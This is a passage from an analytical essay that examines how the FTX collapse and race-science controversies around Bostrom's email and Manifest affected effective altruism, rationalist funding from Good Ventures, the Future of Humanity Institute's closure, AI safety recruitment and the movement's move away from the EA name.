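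By May the Bostrom email had been public for four months, so the low level of worry is mildly reassuring about the email too. But organisers would not hear from a student who read about it and decided to stay away.

Rethink Priorities also surveyed educated and well-informed Americans in February and March 2023, soon after the email and the Swedish grant made the news. The round-up does not report this group separately from the general public. It reports that attitudes among people aware of EA remained positive overall and that about 1% of them mentioned FTX. The few who knew about both EA and FTX had much lower opinions of EA, although the size of the gap was very uncertain.

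A commenter on the round-up objected that asking people what EA means, or where they first heard of it, was too indirect and would miss those who had heard of a scandal and now thought less of the movement. The commenter suggested asking whether people had any concerns about EA and what those were. The objection is even stronger for race science, because it is less closely tied to the definition of EA than Bankman-Fried, the movement's best-known donor.

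The round-up did not test the movement's other controversies, as its authors acknowledged. Asked about them in the comments, one respondent said that FTX had received vastly more media coverage, and that they would have been surprised if a noticeable number of people mentioned something like Bostrom's email. That is a reasonable guess about the public but a less safe one about Washington, where the authors had heard claims that FTX had unusually alarmed people who work in policy. They found this plausible, though one of them suspected that EAs in policy overestimate how much outsiders care about the movement's troubles.

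The clearest damage was among EAs. Rethink Priorities surveyed them in December 2022, and 951 people rated their satisfaction with the movement before and after the FTX collapse. Satisfaction fell for 43%, stayed the same for 53% and rose for 4%. Two-thirds of those whose satisfaction fell lowered their rating by one point on a ten-point scale. More than 30% of respondents said they had substantially lost trust in EA's public figures or leaders. The survey predates the controversy over Bostrom's email, so it can't measure that controversy's effect, but it shows that a scandal can badly hurt a movement among its own members while most outsiders never notice.

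### Views on race within the two communities

Critics allege that tolerance of race science goes beyond a few prominent people. The most useful data come from a January 2020 survey of readers of Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander's blog, which is popular among rationalists. It had 8,043 participants, according to the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2020). Respondents were asked to rate "human biodiversity", defined in the survey as "the belief that races differ genetically in socially relevant ways", from 1 (very unfavourable) to 5 (very favourable).

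*Prevalence of belief in “human biodiversity” amongst self-reported EA respondents* (2023), a blog post from the week after Bostrom's apology, used a survey of a blog's readers to report how self-described effective altruists viewed human biodiversity, on a scale from 1 (unfavourable) to 5 (favourable). Of the 921 who answered the question, 401 chose 1 or 2, 288 chose the midpoint and 232 chose 4 or 5. About a quarter were therefore favourable, 57 of them strongly. Among all the readers surveyed, the favourable share was closer to 30%. The post gives its sample as 993, but its counts add up to 943, including 22 people who left the question blank.

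The post also converted the answers into probabilities and concluded that these EAs gave HBD a credence of about 40%. That number is unreliable, and the post itself calls the exercise not "all that meaningful". The method treats every midpoint answer and every blank as a 50% belief, and together those supply more than a third of the total. Someone who chose the midpoint, 3, may have had no opinion or never have heard of HBD.

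The quarter is harder to dismiss, but it covers only EAs who read one particular blog and chose to fill in a long questionnaire, so it is not an estimate for EA as a whole. The question also did not mention intelligence, and someone could answer favourably because sickle-cell disease is more common in some populations than in others. The post predicted fewer favourable answers to a blunter question about some races being genetically less intelligent. On the other hand, "human biodiversity" is also the name of a political subculture, and a reader could believe its central claim but answer unfavourably because they dislike the subculture.

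Other surveys of rationalists give similar averages. *SSC Survey 2017 Results* reported a mean of 2.7 out of 5 among Slate Star Codex readers, the same as the mean calculated from EAs' 2020 answers. On LessWrong, *2022 Survey Results* reported a mean of 2.9 from 153 answers. The upper quartile was 4, so at least a quarter of the answers were favourable. Only 186 people took the LessWrong survey, compared with 3,083 in 2016, and they were volunteers.

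All three averages fall slightly below the midpoint, so typical respondents were neutral or mildly unfavourable. But a sizeable minority was favourable wherever the results allow a count, which suggests that sympathy for HBD was not confined to a few speakers at Manifest. The surveys include no outside comparison group, so they don't show how these groups compare with other educated people. They also provide very little information about AI safety researchers. Only 32 of the LessWrong respondents gave AI as their field, and the published results don't show how they answered the question about race.

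## Funding, recruitment, policy and the move away from the EA name

In 2024, Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, stopped funding rationalist community building. Moskovitz publicly objected to the people the rationalist community accepts, which suggests that a controversy most of the public never heard about can still do damage if it changes one rich donor's mind. He also had other reasons, and much of what the foundation stopped funding had nothing to do with race.

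### The Good Ventures withdrawal

In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it was leaving a handful of "sub-causes" that made up less than 5% of its annual grants and less than 10% of any one focus area. It closed no whole programme and expected to keep increasing its giving in the remaining areas. It said that rapid expansion had "stretched us too thin", that each new area took up its leaders' time and energy, and that they wanted fewer strategies that they felt "more bought in" to. The foundation added that it had made the decision itself, rather than Open Philanthropy's staff, and that the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work.

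The announcement did not list the sub-causes that Good Ventures would not fund. Open Philanthropy named one, research on whether digital minds could matter morally, and commenters on the EA Forum named others, including the welfare of wild animals and of invertebrates such as farmed shrimp.

Rationalist community building was also on the list. Pollock, in *What Lightcone Infrastructure's financial crunch tells us*, quotes Lightcone's Oliver Habryka as saying that Good Ventures would accept no more recommendations to fund his organisation. According to Habryka, the exclusion covered projects doing "almost any amount" of such work, even if it was a small part of what they did and there was a strong case for them on other grounds. Lightcone, whose forums AI safety researchers use, lost one of its two biggest funders.

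Moskovitz explained himself in a long exchange under the announcement on the EA Forum. He later deleted his account, and the Forum now shows his comments as anonymous. A copy of his profile from before the deletion shows his name on the two most relevant comments. Other comments can be identified as his because people replied to him by name or quoted him elsewhere.

The first of the two comments came after Moskovitz complained that the rationalist community welcomed people with fringe opinions as long as they held one contrarian view that was true. Another user asked whether he meant Richard Hanania and argued that it was unfair to blame rationalists for a guest at Manifest. Moskovitz replied there that rationalists' "decoupling norms" made room for fringe views, even in what he called "guest" spaces, and that an EA Forum post from the week before was a stark example. He said he could not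 control the norms EA chose but could control "whether I fuel it". In the second comment he wrote that he no longer wanted to wake up to "somebody I personally loathe getting platformed" and discover that he had paid for the platform. He named neither the person nor race science, but given the question he was answering, the first comment is hard to read as being about anything else.

Moskovitz called "PR risk" an unnecessarily narrow way to think about the decision, because energy, attention, stress and political influence also limited him more than money did. Some of his examples had little to do with race. He was anxious about retribution for his political work at the national level. After thinking about insect welfare for a long time, he was still not convinced that it deserved money that could go to chickens, cows or pigs. He also said that people in San Francisco reviled him and Tuna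 for supporting Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney, though they had only made a grant in 2019 to a group that later backed Boudin. He concluded that a donor can't escape blame by leaving decisions to an intermediary.

Habryka thought "blacklisting" described the policy better than "focusing". He argued that Good Ventures was ruling out methods, associations and conclusions, when it should have judged organisations by their effect on AI risk. Moskovitz conceded part of this. He said he and Tuna had first tried to remove the problem "with a scalpel", but he could not predict from his impressions at the time of a grant which grantees would later cause trouble. He therefore chose a broad rule and accepted that it would exclude some good work. "I don't want to be responsible for that community anymore," he wrote, even if funding it did more good than harm on average.

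Habryka and Moskovitz also disagreed about how the community's reputation affects fundraising. Habryka believed that its willingness to follow strange ideas had attracted other major donors, such as the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and that abandoning those ideas would reduce total funding. Moskovitz had seen the movement become less appealing to other funders and thought the strange ideas were partly responsible. Neither man offered figures, and both could be right about different donors.

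The withdrawal was announced before the Guardian's article about Manifest, so it was not a response to it. The EA Forum's *Good Ventures* page dates the announcement to 20:59 UTC on 14 June, two days before the article appeared, and by then the foundation had already told the affected grantees. Habryka places the change in Moskovitz's attitude in mid-2023 or early 2024, so Manifest was a new example of something Moskovitz already disliked. The change came after Bostrom's email and the FTX collapse, and possibly after the crisis of November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman and then took him back.

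Objections to tolerance of race science therefore help to explain why Good Ventures dropped the rationalists. They cannot explain why it dropped shrimp.

### AI safety funding after the withdrawal

AI safety funding kept growing. Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, reported in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026) that it had committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It was on track to pass $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Coefficient said it was speeding up because powerful AI might arrive within a few years and because it expected new donors to enter the field.

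These totals show that the field's main funder remained interested in AI risk and that its quarrel was with a community rather than the cause, though they don't show what would have happened without the controversies. Moskovitz had similarly written in 2024 that AI safety deserved more of his limited attention.

Some of the closed areas have since reopened. On 1 October 2025 Open Philanthropy announced that Good Ventures would again consider grants on digital minds. It would also consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work and a few smaller areas, such as research on humanity's long-term strategy, case by case. The announcement did not mention rationalist community building.

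Moskovitz has nevertheless returned to funding alongside rationalists. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), he supplied $29.03 million of the $63.13 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended in its main 2026 round, and Tallinn supplied the rest. Habryka started a grantmaking scheme in July 2026, with Yudkowsky, Scott Alexander and himself among the evaluators. *Lightcone Commons*, his launch post, listed about $5 million from Moskovitz for the first round. On 1 November Manifold Markets, which helped to run Manifest, said that the scheme's funders had collectively decided to give it $275,000. Moskovitz may not have chosen Manifold himself, but he was willing to fund a process run by Habryka, whose organisation he had cut off two years earlier, which suggests that the breach was less complete than it looked in 2024.

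Funders have also become more willing to act on what grantees say in public. In October 2026, SFF withdrew a recommended grant over public statements that it called "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". The notice, as Manifund quotes it, does not describe the content of the statements, so it is unclear whether they concerned race science.

### The closure of the Future of Humanity Institute

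Oxford closed Nick Bostrom's institute on 16 April 2024, fifteen months after his email resurfaced. The institute's troubles began well before then, so the timing alone doesn't show that the email caused the closure.

The Future of Humanity Institute's *FHI Final Report* dates the decline from 2020, when Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's hiring and fundraising. Ough, who interviewed former staff, puts the hiring freeze in late 2020, more than two years before January 2023. The institute had about 40 staff at its peak just before the pandemic, but by June 2022 it was back to its 2017 size. Its largest team, which worked on AI governance, had left in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions and become an independent organisation. A large part of the £13.3 million that Open Philanthropy gave the institute in 2018 was still unspent when it closed.

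The final report, an insider's account, blames "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". It jokingly defines a unit of administrative effort, "the Oxford", as the 308 emails it took to get one small, already approved grant into the institute's account. Other former staff thought the institute shared the blame. Ough quotes one who said that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had run its programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021 in a letter criticising Bostrom for neglecting relations with the university. The Global Priorities Institute, another young institute concerned with big questions, survived in the same faculty.

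When Oxford closed the institute, Bostrom asked whether the email had anything to do with it. He says the university told him no and cited a lack of administrative capacity. Oxford has not contradicted him, but it would have had reasons to give that answer even if the email had played a part.

The email probably made the institute harder to rescue. Oxford suspended Bostrom during its investigation and forbade him to contact his colleagues, which left the institute without a director for about seven of its last fifteen months. During this period, senior staff were looking for ways to save it, such as hiring a chief executive, leaving the university or moving to the physics department. The university didn't answer staff who asked what was happening, because it would discuss the matter only with the director, whom it had suspended. In late 2023, after clearing Bostrom, the faculty decided not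 to renew the remaining contracts. The institute might have survived the email if it had been in good standing, but its standing was poor enough that it might have closed even without the email.

### Recruitment

People who decide against joining a field rarely announce it, so the evidence on recruitment consists mostly of individual accounts and surveys of those who stayed. The forecaster who stayed away from Manifest was already working on AI. An EA Forum user gave a more direct account in 2025, writing that the more influence rationalists had over EA, "the less I want to be a part of it". The user mentioned the racist views of people at Manifest, but complained mainly that rationalists were arrogant and less rational than they believed. Someone put off by race science may well dislike other things about the same people.

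Rethink Priorities asked EAs more systematically in late 2023 why they were dissatisfied with the movement. More of them had become less engaged over the previous year than more engaged. The main reasons were the movement's choice of causes, its leadership, its scandals, and problems of justice, equity, inclusion and diversity. Roughly a fifth of the people who gave a reason called each of these very important, and diversity came up most often when the researchers also counted less important reasons. This is the best sign that the controversies over race lost the movement some goodwill, but it doesn't show how much, because the diversity category also covers the treatment of women and the movement's narrow social make-up, and "scandals" includes FTX.

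Losing a potential EA matters less to AI safety than it once did, because students can now enter the field without passing through EA. Students at Harvard and MIT founded AI safety groups in 2022, before FTX's collapse or the email made EA awkward to advertise. In 2026, Coefficient Giving directed newcomers to BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, and to the AI pages of the careers service 80,000 Hours. It said the field had more promising projects than people to work on them. Scandal could contribute to such a shortage, but a budget that roughly tripled in a year could too.

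Oxford's hiring freeze did more demonstrable harm to recruitment than any of the controversies. The Future of Humanity Institute describes losing "the promising and diverse cohort of junior researchers", and most of that loss came before anyone outside the old mailing list had read Bostrom's email.

### Dropping the EA name

In the same Rethink Priorities survey, about three in ten respondents said they had stopped referring to "EA" while continuing to promote its projects or ideas. That was several times the share who had stopped attending events or donating. The questions were about the aftermath of FTX, so the fraud probably explains the change, though some respondents may also have been thinking of other embarrassments.

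Organisations also moved away from the EA name. By the end of 2023, Open Philanthropy's longtermist team for "effective altruism community growth" had become its team for "global catastrophic risks capacity building". The OpenAI crisis that November gave AI organisations another reason for caution, because two of the directors who removed Altman had ties to EA and much of the press blamed the movement. Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, told WIRED in 2025 that she did not identify with the EA label and thought it "a bit of an outdated term". Several of Anthropic's founders and early backers had been close to EA, so her answer struck many readers as evasive.

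Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. Its post *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) gives the reasons. Outsiders saw the organisation as synonymous with Good Ventures, although it now advised many donors. People also confused it with better-known organisations. "Open" had referred partly to transparency practices that it dropped as it grew, such as publishing notes from nearly every conversation with an expert. The post mentions neither EA nor any controversy.

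Independent evidence supports the first reason. Coefficient Giving (2025) reported that it had directed more than $100 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2024 and more than twice that in 2025. A grantmaker looking for new donors would also want distance from old scandals, and the organisation's first communications director had arrived in the summer of 2024 with instructions to rethink its public image. But the old name never contained "effective altruism", so changing it was a poor way to gain that distance. The organisation also still invites applications for EA events.

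The Long-Term Future Fund, one of the movement's own grantmakers, went further and announced in August 2026 that it was closing. Manifund now lists it under the name of its successor, the Transformative AI Fund. None of the thirteen funders in Manifund's table has "effective altruism" in its name. Most of the new names refer to AI or to nothing in particular, as one would expect of a field that has outgrown the movement that started it. "Longtermism" was also the least popular label in Rethink Priorities' tests. The timing of the earlier changes fits FTX and the OpenAI crisis better than it fits race science, and none of the organisations named here gave race science as a reason.

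### Attacks in Washington and London

EA's influence on AI policy became a press story in the autumn of 2023. In September, Laurie Clarke reported for Politico that people worried about extinction were shaping Rishi Sunak's AI plans in Britain. In October, Brendan Bordelon reported, also for Politico, that Open Philanthropy was funding AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. The critics they quoted objected to a billionaire's money buying access, a focus on speculative dangers at the expense of present ones, and licensing rules that would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from competition.

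Donald Trump's officials later directed the complaint about competition at Anthropic. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The dispute worsened sharply in February 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, accused the company of hiding behind "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'" and said he would designate it a risk to the military's supply chain. Trump called it a "radical left, woke company".

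Hegseth's statement shows that EA's name had become a useful insult at the top of the American government. But calling a company woke is the opposite of accusing it of tolerating racists, and the movement would have faced the same accusation if it had never invited Hanania to an event. Race science could still count against AI safety with left-leaning legislators and their staff, who have more reason to care about it and who seldom explain in public why they declined a meeting.

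Funders have responded to the charges about money. Manifund reports that when Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures invest in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies, they now donate their stakes to the Against Malaria Foundation by default, so that they have no financial interest in the policies they fund. The Astralis Foundation, which supports AI governance work in Europe and Asia, takes no money from major AI companies or their employees.

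Meanwhile, governments began to address the risks of advanced AI. Two months after Expo exposed the Future of Life Institute's letter to the Swedish foundation, the institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Thousands of people signed it, including Yoshua Bengio. In November 2023, while Bostrom's institute was being wound down, 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration in Britain, raising concerns that included problems of human control over advanced AI.

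Britain had created a public body to study AI risks. In February 2025 it renamed the body the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute's Alignment Project is now a pooled fund of more than £27 million for research on making AI systems do what people intend. Its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a charitable fund in the same donor network as SFF and Coefficient Giving.
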